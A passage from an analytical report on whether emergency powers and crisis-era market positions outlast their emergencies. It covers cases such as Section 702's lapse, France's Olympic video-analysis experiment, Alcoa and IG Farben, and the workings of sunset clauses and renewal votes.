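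After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target it wanted to watch through American companies. For 349,823 targets, that would mean about 1,400 applications every working day. The government would probably drop many targets and pursue others from outside the United States, where it needs no court order to spy on foreigners. Six days before the lapse, two Republican committee chairmen suggested drafting an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

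The lapse changed little at first, so lawmakers were in no rush when Roll Call published *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) a month later. The politics changed after the Democrats made gains in the November midterm elections. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a Republican senator's plan to revive the power through the annual defence bill before the new Congress met. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act quickly, because next year "it's going to be a very different 702". His Senate counterpart, Mark Warner, was pushing for quick action too, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). More than 25 civil society groups objected to using the defence bill and asked Congress to stop agencies buying Americans' data from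 commercial brokers, another way to get information without a warrant.

Congress had not restored Section 702 by early December 2026. The law's supporters include senior members of both parties, so the lapse may well be temporary, as Section 215's was in 2015.

### British identity cards and phone records

Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939, at the start of the war, to help with conscription, security and rationing. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the register behind the cards, and police had got used to asking for the cards in routine encounters.

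In December 1950 a policeman in London stopped a motorist, Clarence Willcock, who refused to show his identity card. The magistrates convicted him but imposed no punishment, and he appealed. The High Court upheld the conviction in 1951. The 1939 Act stayed in force by default until the government formally declared the emergency over, and the government still had not done so six years after the war. But the lord chief justice, Lord Goddard, criticised the police for using a wartime law in this way, and the publicity helped to turn opinion against the cards. A new Conservative government abolished them in February 1952, while some food was still rationed.

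When Britain abolished its wartime identity cards, the police lost the power to demand them, but the state kept the population register. The National Health Service had adopted the register for its own records, and people's wartime registration numbers became their health service numbers.

After the train bombings in Madrid in 2004 and the attacks on London in 2005, the European Union required telephone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. The EU's highest court struck down the requirement in April 2014. That July the British government introduced emergency legislation, the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Bill, to keep the practice going. It became law within four days, and Parliament set it to expire at the end of 2016.

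The clause gave Parliament two years to reconsider the powers, and in the meantime the High Court found parts of the Act unlawful. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 then replaced it, making its powers permanent and extending them. The government could now require companies to keep a record, for up to a year, of the internet services each customer connected to. After further defeats in court, the government narrowed officials' access to the data and added independent approval.

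### France's Olympic experiment

France introduced its system ahead of a scheduled event, the 2024 Paris Olympics, so it is only loosely an emergency measure. In May 2023 Parliament allowed software to analyse images from security cameras at sports and cultural events. The software alerts security staff when it detects something on a set list, such as a sudden crowd movement or an abandoned object. The law ruled out facial recognition. The government justified the system by citing the risk of terrorism and serious violence, and presented it as an experiment that would end on 31 March 2025.

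The French government first tried to extend the experiment to the end of 2027 through *Amendement n° 237 (Rect)* (Assemblée nationale), which it attached to a bill on transport security. In April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck out the amendment as unrelated to the bill. La Quadrature du Net (2025), a French digital rights group, later cited this ruling in another case. The experiment had no legal basis for most of a year. In February 2026 Parliament adopted a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics that revived it until 2027.

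Within six months Parliament had extended it again. The Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 907* (2026) put the government's proposal into a wide-ranging security bill known as RIPOST, with an end date of 31 December 2030. It also allowed the software to be used at political events such as summits, and in public places that the interior minister lists as particularly exposed, such as tourist sites. The Constitutional Council upheld almost all of the law in August. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), authorisations that used to last a few weeks can now last three months and be renewed without limit while the threat persists. The group doubts that this condition will limit much, since officials had already classed Taylor Swift concerts as high-risk events.

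The experiment's results did not drive these extensions. In the February 2026 debate, a deputy quoted an evaluation that had found uneven performance and uncertain results for crowd movements (Assemblée nationale, *2e séance du 2 février 2026*, 2026). The human rights league LDH (2026) complained that the authorities were treating the lack of conclusive results as a reason to continue. The government's amendment does present wider use as a way to test the technology in more varied conditions. This argument has some merit, because a few events may not be enough to judge the software. But good results would also have been a reason to continue, so it is hard to see which results would have ended the experiment.

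The Assemblée nationale has also passed a bill, not yet law, that would let shops use similar software to prevent theft. La Quadrature du Net reports that negotiators from the two chambers kept a similar measure out of the RIPOST law, so the expansion to new uses has met some resistance.

### Covid tracing

*What Happens to Civic Space After COVID?*, by ICNL, a legal group that tracks civic freedoms, counted 175 countries with emergency pandemic measures. It warned that such measures can remain after the threat subsides, as they did after 11 September, and described Sri Lankan intelligence agencies harassing organisations under the guise of contact tracing. However, the tracing apps of most rich democracies did not outlast the emergency.

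Many of these apps used a system that Apple and Google designed. Each phone broadcast random codes over Bluetooth, changed them every few minutes, and stored the codes it received from other phones. When a user tested positive, their phone's recent codes went to a public list, and every other phone checked that list against the codes it had stored. No government office held a record of who had met whom, so the police had little data to request. England and Wales closed their app in April 2023, and Germany's stopped issuing warnings at about the same time.

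Australia's COVID-19 contact-tracing app sent a user's record of contacts to a central database only if the user tested positive and agreed to upload it. The law made it a crime to use the data for anything but contact tracing. The government switched the app off in August 2022, after it had cost about A$21 million and found two cases that human tracers had missed.

Singapore also let health officials upload contact data from phones, and ministers promised to use it only for tracing. In January 2021 a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data under the ordinary criminal procedure code, without a new law, and had already done so in a murder case despite the promise. After a public outcry, Parliament limited police access to seven categories of serious crime. The government still ended the scheme in February 2023 and deleted the data, apart from records from the murder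 case.

During the Covid pandemic, a green, yellow or red health code on a person's phone in China determined whether they could enter a station or a shop. In June 2022 officials in Zhengzhou turned codes red for more than 1,300 bank customers, many of whom wanted to protest over their frozen deposits. The authorities punished five officials. When China ended its zero-Covid policy that December, the government closed the national travel-tracking app and most places stopped checking health codes. Wuxi announced that it had destroyed more than a billion items of personal data, while Shanghai's code became a general pass for city services.

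In March 2020, Israel's government ordered its domestic security service to trace people infected with COVID-19 using an existing phone-tracking system, which the service had secretly built for counterterrorism. The Supreme Court restricted the practice a year later. The tracing ended, but the security service kept the system.

The contact-tracing apps probably ended so cleanly because they needed millions of volunteers, who lost interest as the pandemic faded, while SHAMROCK needed only the cooperation of a few companies. Contact records also lose their value to a health ministry within weeks, but an old telegram can still interest an intelligence agency years later.

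### Sorting the cases

In the table below, "ended" means that both the legal authority and the system are gone. "Capability kept" means that the authority has lapsed or narrowed, but the equipment, the data or another legal route remains. "Normalised" means that ordinary law now authorises the system.

| System | Outcome | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK, 1945–75 | Ended | The NSA's other interception |
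| Collection under Section 702 | Ended in law, capability kept | Orders that run until March 2027 |
| Bulk phone records, 2001–15, and their successor | Ended | Records held by the phone companies |
| Section 215 for other records | Ended in law, capability kept | Older investigations and the pre-2001 law |
| British identity cards | Ended in law, capability kept | The register, in the health service |
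| British data retention | Normalised | Wider retention, with independent approval |
| French algorithmic video | Normalised in practice | An "experiment" until the end of 2030 |
| Apps in Germany, Australia, and England and Wales | Ended | Little or nothing |
| Singapore's tracing scheme | Ended | Records from one murder case |
| Chinese health codes | Mostly ended, capability kept in some cities | City service codes |
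| Israeli security service tracing | Ended in law, capability kept | The tracking system |

Some of these labels are debatable. The French system still has an end date, so it does not meet the strict definition of normalisation, and Section 702 could be back in force within weeks.

These cases are not a random sample, so the table cannot give a reliable survival rate. Most are well known because of a leak, a lawsuit, a parliamentary inquiry or a scandal. A secret programme that is still running cannot appear in the list, and one that an agency quietly closed decades ago probably won't either. Exposure may also have ended some of the American programmes, so the programmes researchers can study may have ended sooner than those they cannot. The number of cases depends on how one divides them. Treating Section 215 as a single case, for example, would remove one of the four clean endings.

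## What happened to market positions gained in wars and crises

A legislature can end a surveillance programme by letting the law that authorises it lapse, although agencies sometimes carry on without a legal basis. A firm that wins a large share of a market during a crisis needs no such basis, so by default it keeps its position after the emergency until customers leave, rivals enter or a government intervenes.

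### Two ways to measure concentration

The *four-firm share* is the percentage of a market's sales that goes to its four largest firms. The *Herfindahl index* is the sum of the squares of every firm's share:

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_N^2$$

When shares are measured in percentage points, a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score.

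Two markets can have the same four-firm share but very different index values. Suppose one company sells 85% of a country's fuel and fifteen dealers sell 1% each. The four-firm share is 88% and the index is 7,240. If four companies sell 22% each and twelve dealers sell 1% each, the four-firm share is still 88%, but the index is only 1,948, about the same as in a market with five equal firms. The American competition authorities' 2023 guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

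A merger between firms with shares *a* and *b* raises the index by 2*ab*, the difference between (*a* + *b*)² and *a*² + *b*². A break-up into firms with those shares lowers it by the same amount.

### How the Second World War ended Alcoa's monopoly

The Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) was the only American maker of primary aluminium (metal made from ore, not scrap) from 1909 until 1941. Knox (1950), the federal judge who had to decide whether to break up the company, reviewed its record in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America*. From 1934 to 1938, Alcoa's share of the market including imports averaged a little over 90%.

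The First World War had already raised Alcoa's share once, to 99.99% in 1918, because it kept most foreign metal out of the American market and created no new American producers. That gain was gone by 1921, when the share was down to 67.9%, although it was soon back above 80%.

During the Second World War the American government paid for nine new aluminium smelters. Together they could make over 1.3 billion pounds of metal a year, about twice the capacity of Alcoa's own plants in 1947. Alcoa built several of the nine for the government but did not own them.

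In 1937 the Justice Department sued Alcoa for monopolising the aluminium market. An appeals court ruled against the company in March 1945, but Judge Learned Hand put off any decision on a break-up until the government had disposed of its wartime aluminium plants, because the sales might create enough competition by themselves. The Surplus Property Act of 1944 directed officials to dispose of the plants in a way that fostered competition, and they gave this priority over recovering the government's money.

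Making a pound of aluminium took ten kilowatt-hours of cheap electricity and two pounds of alumina, an oxide refined from over four pounds of dried ore. A newcomer therefore needed more than a smelter, so officials leased each one a chain of plants. Reynolds, a foil manufacturer that had opened two smelters of its own in 1941 with a government loan, leased two government smelters, an alumina refinery and a rolling mill. Kaiser, which was new to aluminium, leased the same combination. Both firms began as tenants in 1946 and had bought most of the plants by the end of 1949. Alcoa also had to license important alumina technology to its competitors without royalties, according to Smith, a historian of the company.

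The table gives market shares from Knox's ruling and the concentration measures that follow from them:

| Market | Alcoa | Reynolds | Kaiser | Four-firm share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary production, 1940 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,000 |
| Primary production, 1948 | 52.3% | 27.1% | 20.6% | 100% | 3,894 |
| Primary capacity, 1950 ruling | 51% | 31% | 18% | 100% | 3,886 |
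| Primary metal sold to independent manufacturers, 1948 | 85% | 10% | 5% | 100% | 7,350 |
| All metal, including imports and old scrap, 1948 | 46.8% | 22.0% | 15.3% | At least 84% | About 2,900 |

The concentration index for primary production fell by about 60%, while the four-firm share did not change because there were still fewer than four firms. The industry looks less competitive if the market is limited to the primary metal that independent manufacturers bought, since Alcoa still supplied 85% of it. Knox gave this little weight, because Reynolds and Kaiser made more money by turning their metal into sheet than by selling it raw, and could have sold more raw metal.

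Some of the change would have happened without the sales, since Reynolds had already entered. If the government had scrapped the four smelters instead, Alcoa would have had about 82% of the 1950 capacity and Reynolds 18%, and the index would have been about 7,100. If Alcoa had bought all four, it would have had 89% and the index would have been about 8,100. So between half and two thirds of the fall from 10,000 came from the government's decision to sell the plants to Alcoa's rivals. This assumes none of the firms would have built other plants in response.

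The newcomers were not fully independent at first. Kaiser bought 92% of its ore from Alcoa between 1946 and 1949, under an arrangement that could run until 1963. Alcoa and Reynolds also had enough spare capacity to replace three quarters of Kaiser's output in a weak market. Knox nevertheless declined to break Alcoa up. Two brothers had been running Alcoa and its Canadian sister company, Aluminium Limited, and Knox required the families who controlled both firms to give up their shares in one or the other. The court kept the power to reopen the case for five years. Cashin (1957) refused the government's request for another five years in *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*.

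By 1958 three more American companies were making primary aluminium, some of them with help from defence programmes begun during the Korean War. Reynolds remained a competitor until Alcoa bought it in 2000, more than half a century after the government sold off its plants. A crisis can therefore leave a market less concentrated for decades.

### Who owned the assets at the end

Congress could influence the aluminium market because the government owned the plants when the war ended. The government also owned the synthetic rubber industry. After Japan's conquest of South-East Asia in 1942 cut off most of America's natural rubber, the government spent about $700 million on synthetic rubber factories, which tyre, oil and chemical companies ran for it. Private investors had not built such factories because natural rubber was usually cheap. Streb found in *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological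 Change?* that firms would make the main type of synthetic rubber only if the government guaranteed prices and sales.

The government kept the rubber plants for ten years after the war. In 1953 Congress ordered their sale, again with instructions to foster competition, and required the attorney general to review the plan. In 1955 Firestone and Goodyear each bought plants they had been running for the government, and oil companies such as Shell and Phillips bought others. No single company had dominated the wartime programme as Alcoa had dominated aluminium, and the firms had agreed to share patents. The sale mostly transferred plants to the companies already operating them, but it created a private industry that would probably have grown much more slowly without the war.

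The railways are the opposite case, because the government ran them without owning them. It took control in December 1917, paid the companies rent based on their earlier profits, and ran the lines as one system through the Railroad Administration. William McAdoo, who had been in charge, asked for five more years of government control, and the unions backed a plan for public ownership. But Congress gave the lines back on 1 March 1920, and the same companies resumed competing over the same routes.

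Regulation outlasted federal control of the railways. The Transportation Act of 1920 let the Interstate Commerce Commission set minimum as well as maximum rates, and required it to draw up a plan for merging the railways into a limited number of systems. The commission published its plan in 1929, but the companies never carried it out. Because the companies still owned the track, the government could merge them only by persuading or forcing them.

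### Radio patents

Companies can also own a wartime industry through patents. After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, the Navy took over most commercial radio stations and promised manufacturers protection against patent lawsuits, so each could use the others' inventions. That protection ended with the war. Several companies held patents on parts of a good radio, so none could make one without infringing the others' patents.

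Naval officers feared that the British-controlled Marconi company would dominate communication across the Atlantic. They encouraged General Electric to buy Marconi's American subsidiary, and General Electric formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in October 1919 to do so. Over the next two years, RCA, General Electric, AT&T and Westinghouse pooled their patents. Congress had rejected a proposal to give the Navy control of radio, so the Navy lost its wartime powers and RCA, a private company, took over much of their purpose.

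RCA's founders intended it to serve ships and transatlantic telegraphy. When home broadcasting took off after 1920, the patent pool turned out to cover that too, so by the late 1920s RCA was charging rival makers of radio sets a 7.5% royalty. Arthur's adoption model suggests that an early advantage matters most in a field that is still new, and in 1919 hardly anyone was selling radios to households.

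The Justice Department sued RCA and its parent companies in 1930. In a consent decree (a court-enforced settlement) of November 1932, General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA, and the companies' exclusive patent arrangements ended. RCA, now independent, kept its factories, its broadcasting network NBC, and its right to license a large collection of patents, and it remained one of the strongest companies in the industry. Its hold on television patents loosened only after another consent decree in 1958. General Electric bought the company back in 1986.

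Patents were easier to deal with in aluminium, where officials could settle the licensing while they still had plants to sell. With RCA, the government waited until eleven years after the company was formed before suing to undo an arrangement it had helped set up.

### Break-ups imposed after defeat

The strongest test of whether a market position can be undone comes from defeated countries, where the victors could order it. Several German chemical firms formed a cartel in 1916, during the First World War, and merged into a single company, IG Farben, in 1925. It made synthetic fuel and rubber for the Nazi war effort, used forced labour and built a plant at Auschwitz. The Allies seized it in 1945.

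American officials wanted to divide IG Farben into many small firms because they thought a democratic government should be independent of big business. Müller shows in *Sovereignty Trade-Offs between Politics and the Economy* that West German officials and businessmen worked together to weaken the plan. The West German officials let business representatives conduct much of the negotiation because they thought the new state needed large exporters to pay its way.

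*Competition and Innovation* (Poege 2022) traces the break-up of IG Farben, which in 1951 and 1952 produced three large companies, BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, and about a dozen smaller ones. The split followed the boundaries of the occupation zones and, roughly, the firms that had existed before 1925. Each successor received most of the patents from its own laboratories and a royalty-free licence to use the rest. The authorities in the American zone at first split the Hoechst works into much smaller units, but most of those had reunited by 1952. The overall split lasted without major change until 1970, and the three large companies never merged back into one.

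To measure the effect on innovation, Poege calculated the Herfindahl index from patents instead of sales. The four-firm share would have missed most of the change, because the break-up often replaced the largest patent holder with three firms that were all still in the top four. Chemical technologies that the break-up affected to different degrees had followed similar trends before 1952. Afterwards, a technology in which the break-up reduced the index by 200 points had about 77% more patents than one it did not affect. Most of the increase came from companies that had never belonged to IG Farben. The estimates hold up after allowing for bomb damage, the dismantling of factories and the division of the country.

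A legal shell with IG Farben's name continued, officially in liquidation, until it went bankrupt in 2003, half a century after the company had lost its function.

In Japan the Allies set out to break up the *zaibatsu*, groups of companies in many industries, each controlled by a family through a holding company. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, had increased their share of the country's corporate capital from about a tenth in 1937 to about a quarter by the end of the war. The occupation authorities dissolved the holding companies, sold the families' shares to the public, and split the trading houses of Mitsui and Mitsubishi into more than a hundred firms each. In early 1948 they listed 325 more companies for possible break-up. By then the United States wanted Japan to be an economically strong ally in the Cold War, and fewer than twenty of the 325 had to reorganise.

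Much of the old zaibatsu structure came back. Mitsubishi's trading house had reassembled by 1954 and Mitsui's by 1959. The authorities split the main steelmaker in two in 1950, and the halves merged again in 1970. The occupation had left the big banks whole, and companies from the same former zaibatsu grouped around them, lent to one another and bought one another's shares. But the zaibatsu families never regained control, and holding companies remained illegal until 1997.

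The Mitsui and Mitsubishi trading companies and the small units of Hoechst were too small to do well alone, and regrouped within about a decade. BASF, Bayer and Hoechst each had laboratories, factories, patents and a name that customers knew, so they had less to gain from a merger. The Japanese steelmakers don't fit this pattern, since both were large and still merged after twenty years. The size of the pieces probably mattered, but so did whether the government at the time opposed a merger.

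### Mergers made in a depression

Economic crises can also concentrate markets without any government plan. After the American economy fell into a deep depression in 1893, manufacturers with expensive new factories kept producing to cover their costs. Prices collapsed, and agreements to hold them up kept failing. From 1895 the courts also made clear that price-fixing cartels were illegal but mergers were not. When share prices recovered later in the decade, firms merged instead.

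According to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019), about 1,800 firms disappeared into nearly 160 combinations between the mid-1890s and 1904. By a conservative estimate, about a third of the combinations began with more than 70% of their market and half with more than 40%. A firm with a 70% share gives its market a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 4,900, higher than that of American aluminium after the war.

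Most of these positions did not last. In *The Great Merger Movement*, a summary of her 1985 book, Lamoreaux explains that the combinations raised their prices, which attracted new competitors, and that their market shares then shrank rapidly. Many of the combinations were also less efficient than the newcomers. The exceptions were able to keep competitors out. US Steel, for example, bought up so much iron ore that it led a small group of producers for decades, which eventually hurt the industry when foreign companies developed better technology.

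Antitrust action came later than new competition and affected fewer firms. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil and American Tobacco in 1911 because of how they had treated competitors, not because of their size, and in 1920 it declined to break up US Steel. Even before these cases, in 1892, an Ohio court had ordered Standard Oil to leave the trust that held its group together, but its owners later rebuilt the group under a different legal form, as a New Jersey holding company. New competitors did more than the courts to erode the typical combination, but they could not dislodge a firm that owned the ore.

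The mergers did have a lasting effect on invention. Creanza (2025), in *Factories of Ideas?*, used handwritten records of more than 2,600 merging firms. Companies that had held patents before they merged then produced about six more a year than comparable companies that did not merge, roughly four times their earlier rate. Many set up research laboratories, which Creanza found made inventors more productive. Between 1905 and 1940, the merger wave raised the number of breakthrough patents in the country by an estimated 13%. It raised the number by 30% in fields close to science, such as chemistry and electronics, and lowered it by nearly 7% in other fields.

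Creanza's estimates cannot separate the effect of size from that of market power, because the mergers increased both. They also assume that merging and non-merging companies were on similar paths, which the flat trends before the mergers support. If the estimates are right, the depression's effect on who did research outlasted its effect on who dominated most markets. A count of the combinations that kept their market share would not show this.

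### American banks after 2008

Banking concentrated much faster during the financial crisis of 2008 than it had before. In March JPMorgan Chase agreed to buy the investment bank Bear Stearns, with help from the Federal Reserve. In September the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a surviving New Deal agency, seized Washington Mutual and sold its banking business to JPMorgan the same day. Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, and Bank of America bought the mortgage lender Countrywide and the investment bank Merrill Lynch.

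The four largest banks held roughly 26% of domestic deposits in 2007, roughly 35% in 2009, and still about 35% in 2024. The Herfindahl index for the national market stayed far below 1,800 throughout because thousands of smaller banks remained, but many customers choose only among the banks with branches nearby.

The government had briefly controlled Washington Mutual, as it had the aluminium plants, but it had no time to find or create a newcomer. Depositors needed a working bank the next morning, and few institutions could take one over that quickly. The law also made it easier to sell to a very large bank. Since 1994 a bank has generally been barred from buying one in another state if it would then hold more than 10% of national deposits, but Congress exempted purchases of failing banks. JPMorgan used the exemption again in May 2023 to buy First Republic, when it was already above the limit.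 The limit therefore restrains the largest banks less in a crisis, when they can grow fastest.

The federal government sold the shares it had taken in the big banks during the rescue, at an overall profit, and did not use them to break up the banks. In May 2010 the Senate voted 61 to 33 against an amendment that would have capped the size of the largest banks and forced some to shrink. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that July, limited further mergers but left the existing banks intact.

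The four banks' share might have risen anyway. The number of American banks had been falling since the mid-1980s, as states and then Congress lifted restrictions on interstate branches. Kwoka (2017) cites a study that found the four-firm share in finance rose from 24% to 35% between 1982 and 2012, or about 0.37 points a year. At that rate, the four largest banks would have gone from 26% of deposits in 2007 to about 27% in 2009 and 32% in 2024. Their actual share was therefore about 8 points above the trend just after the crisis and about 3 points above it fifteen years later.

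This calculation is rough because the trend covers many financial industries and measures revenue instead of deposits. The trend also includes the crisis itself, which makes it look steeper, and a flatter trend would leave a bigger gap today. But the calculation shows how a sudden rise that nobody reverses can lose importance if the market was already heading the same way.

### Crises and the long-run trend

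The same question applies to the whole economy. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, used tax statistics to estimate how much of all corporate assets the largest 1% of American corporations held. The figures are averages for each decade:

| Sector | 1930s | 1950s | 1970s | 1990s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corporations | 72% | 74% | 85% | 93% | 97% |
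| Manufacturing | 67% | 70% | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| Finance, insurance and real estate | 66% | 72% | 82% | 92% | 96% |
| Retail and wholesale trade | 49% | 44% | 54% | 74% | 86% |

The overall share rose only 2 points across the Second World War, from the 1930s to the 1950s, and then 11 points over the next twenty years. In manufacturing, where the government placed most of its war contracts, the share rose 3 points and then 15. The tax rules probably exaggerate even the small wartime rise. From 1934 to 1941 most corporate groups had to file separate returns for their subsidiaries, so a large group could appear in the statistics as several smaller companies, which lowers the figure for the 1930s.

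A share of 93% cannot rise by another 11 points, so later decades are easier to compare using the share held by the other 99% of corporations. In finance, insurance and real estate, that share fell from 18% in the 1970s to 8% in the 1990s and 4% in the 2010s. It fell by more than half over the first twenty years and by half over the next twenty, which included the 2008 crisis. These figures show no sign of a faster decline, although averages for the whole sector could easily hide what happened to banks.

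Across the economy, crises seem to have added little to an existing rise in concentration. Kwon and colleagues point to other explanations from earlier research, including technology, economies of scale and the enforcement of competition law. Their main series relies on tax statistics that begin in 1918, so it does not cover the merger wave of 1895 to 1904. In their separate figures for manufacturing, the hundred largest firms held about 20% of assets in 1909 and over 50% by the 1970s, so most of the rise in manufacturing concentration came after the wave.

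These figures are also weak evidence about competition in any one market, as Kwon and colleagues stress. A large company that expands into a new town or product raises national concentration but may give local customers more choice. The aluminium industry went from one producer to three in the 1940s, but this could hardly affect the national figures, because Alcoa, Reynolds and Kaiser were all large enough to be in the top 1%.

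## Sunset clauses, renewal votes and other ways of ending a measure

Most laws stay in force until a legislature repeals them. Legislators who expect a crisis to pass can reverse this default with a sunset clause, which ends a measure unless they vote to keep it. How much a sunset clause helps depends on how often the renewal vote fails.

### What the default rule changes

Suppose parliament can write the imaginary Fuel Control Board's rationing power in two ways. In the first, the power lapses each year unless parliament votes to renew it, and the vote fails 40% of the time. In the second, the power continues until parliament repeals it, which has a 3% chance of happening in any year. If a measure's hazard rate *h*, its chance of ending in a given year, is constant, the measure lasts 1/*h* years on average. The first version therefore lasts 2.5 years on average and the second about 33.

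| Rule | Average life | Still in force after 5 years | After 10 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly renewal, 40% of votes fail | 2.5 years | 8% | 0.6% | Almost none |
| Yearly renewal, 5% of votes fail | 20 years | 77% | 60% | 28% |
| Continues until repeal, 3% chance a year | 33 years | 86% | 74% | 47% |

All of this assumes that the yearly chances are constant and independent, so a vote is as likely to fail in year twenty as in year one, whatever happened in between.

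The same parliament could produce both the 40% and the 3%. Suppose that in 40% of years there is no majority for keeping the power. Under yearly renewal, the power would end in any of those years. If it continues by default, its opponents must also find time for a repeal bill, which they manage in a quarter of those years. They must then get the bill past the upper house and the president, which works 30% of the time. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.25 by 0.3 gives 0.03, or 3%. Delay and vetoes, which protect a power that continues by default, can end one that needs yearly renewal.

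### How renewal becomes routine

The chance that a renewal vote fails probably changes from one vote to the next. If it started at 40% and halved after each successful vote, because legislators got used to voting yes, about 39% of measures would never lapse.

Votes can also get easier without anyone changing their mind. Suppose half of all measures are unpopular and have a 75% chance of failing each annual vote, while the other half have a 5% chance. The average failure rate at the first vote is still 40%, but the average life is almost 11 years, instead of the 2.5 years expected if every measure had a 40% chance of failing. By the second vote the failure rate has dropped to 20%, because most of the unpopular measures have gone. A run of easy renewals is therefore weak evidence that legislators have stopped thinking about what they are renewing.

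Israel has the best-known long-running state of emergency. Its provisional government declared it on 19 May 1948, when the country was five days old and at war, so that it could requisition supplies. The war ended within a year, but the emergency continued by default for decades. Al-Monitor (2018) suggests that someone forgot to revoke it or found it too convenient to give up. A Basic Law that took effect in 1996 (Israel's Basic Laws serve as its constitution) limited each declaration to a year, but let parliament renew it any number of times by simple majority.

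Changing the default rule did not end Israel's state of emergency. In December 2024 the Knesset renewed it by 29 votes to 7, with two abstentions and 82 of the 120 members absent, according to JNS's *Israel’s state of emergency extended for a year*. If each vote had a 40% chance of failing, the chance of 25 renewals in a row would be about three in a million.

Members have a reason to keep voting for renewal, because dozens of laws and orders apply only while the emergency lasts, according to Adalah's *Basic Law*. One is a 1979 law that allows detention without trial. A member who would drop most of these laws still has to vote for renewal if one of them seems indispensable. Governments have also used the emergency for purposes that have little to do with war. They used emergency regulations to provide housing for immigrants from the former Soviet Union in the early 1990s, as the Israel Democracy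 Institute's *Operation Rising Lion* (2025) notes, and to end industrial action at the Atomic Energy Commission in 2017.

In 1999 the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the Supreme Court to end the country's state of emergency. Under pressure from the judges, the government and the Knesset began detaching laws from the emergency so that it could lapse safely. The court dismissed the petition in 2012, and the work was still unfinished about twenty years after the petition was filed. The Israel Democracy Institute's *State of Emergency in Israel* warned that the replacement laws might be worse than the emergency, because one bill would have allowed detention without trial in ordinary times as well.

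In April 2024 the Knesset passed a temporary wartime order that depended on the emergency, and the government used it to close Al Jazeera's offices. In December 2025 the Knesset extended the order to the end of 2027 and removed the link to the emergency, so the order would now stay in force if the emergency ended. Al-Quds' *Knesset Approves Extension of 'Al Jazeera Law' for Two Years* (2025) calls the law permanent, but Israel National News reports that it still has an end date.

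Votes to renew emergency measures sometimes fail in Israel. Ynet's *Vote on Extending Emergency Orders for Reservists Fails Again* reports that a committee voted 7 to 4 against extending emergency orders for reserve soldiers, after the coalition failed to assemble a majority.

State law lets New York City keep its rent rules only during a housing emergency, defined as a rental vacancy rate of 5% or less. Few apartments are still under the rent control that dates from the Second World War, but a later system, rent stabilisation, covers about a million. Roughly every three years the Census Bureau surveys the city's housing, and the City Council then votes on whether the emergency continues. Every survey since 1965 has found a rate below 5%. The rate came close in 2021, at 4.5%, but fell to 1.4% in 2023.

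New York's rent rules may help keep its vacancy rate low. In San Francisco, the economists Rebecca Diamond, Tim McQuade and Franklin Qian found that rent control made tenants up to 20% more likely to stay at their address and led landlords to cut the supply of rental housing by 15%. When fewer tenants move, fewer apartments are empty on the day of the survey. New York's shortage has other causes, including how little the city builds. But a numerical test is a poor way to decide when to end a measure if the measure affects the number.

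Until 2019 the New York state legislature also had to renew the rent laws every few years. In 1997 Joseph Bruno, the Republican leader of the state Senate, threatened to let them lapse. The deal that followed renewed them for six years and gave landlords more ways to raise rents and take apartments out of regulation. The deadline gave the landlords' allies bargaining power, though never enough to end the system. After the Democrats won the Senate in 2018, the legislature made the laws permanent and abolished most of the ways landlords could take apartments out of regulation.

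### What studies of sunset clauses can identify

In Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020), the legal scholar Chrystie Swiney reviewed the Covid orders of nearly 60 democracies. More than 90% had set end dates, from seven days in New Zealand to two years in Britain, and virtually all had already extended them, New Zealand at least seven times. But she was writing in June 2020, when the pandemic was still spreading and most governments had good reason to extend. Her survey also cannot be used to compare countries with and without end dates, because only five had none. One was Hungary, whose government gave up its open-ended decree powers that month.

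The evidence on American agencies is mixed. Lewis found that temporary agencies faced more than three times the usual risk of termination, while a sunset clause had no clear effect on the New Deal bodies. Neither result isolates the effect of the clause, because Congress tends to put end dates on agencies it already expects to close, and those agencies might have closed early without one.

The Patriot Act allows a closer comparison because it contained both temporary and permanent provisions. Congress gave 16 surveillance sections an end date of December 2005 and left most of the Act permanent. In March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 permanent in one vote. It gave new end dates to the other two, Section 215 and a power to follow a suspect from phone to phone, and they expired in 2020. The comparison is still imperfect, because Congress had put end dates mostly on the powers that worried it.

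American states have tried sunset rules on a larger scale. Colorado passed the first law putting agencies on a timetable for abolition in 1976, and 35 other states followed within about five years. By 1990, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney, a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws. Texas kept its law and has since abolished about forty agencies outright and about fifty more whose functions it moved elsewhere, so the work continued after more than half of these closures.

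A sunset clause may also help a measure pass. Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel studied bills in the US Congress of 2007–08 and found that including such a clause made a bill more likely to become law. Suppose a clause raises the chance from 40% to 60%, and the power would last 33 years without one. Without the clause, its expected time in force is 0.4 × 33, or about 13 years. With the clause, it is 1.5 years if 40% of annual renewals fail, but 12 years if 5% do, so the clause barely reduces the expected time in force when renewal is routine.

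### Ackerman's escalator and Vermeule's objection

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) proposes that after a major terrorist attack, each renewal of a state of emergency should be harder to pass than the last. The executive could act alone for a week, or two weeks if the legislature was not sitting. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two or three months, and successive two-month extensions after that would need 60%, then 70%, then 80%.

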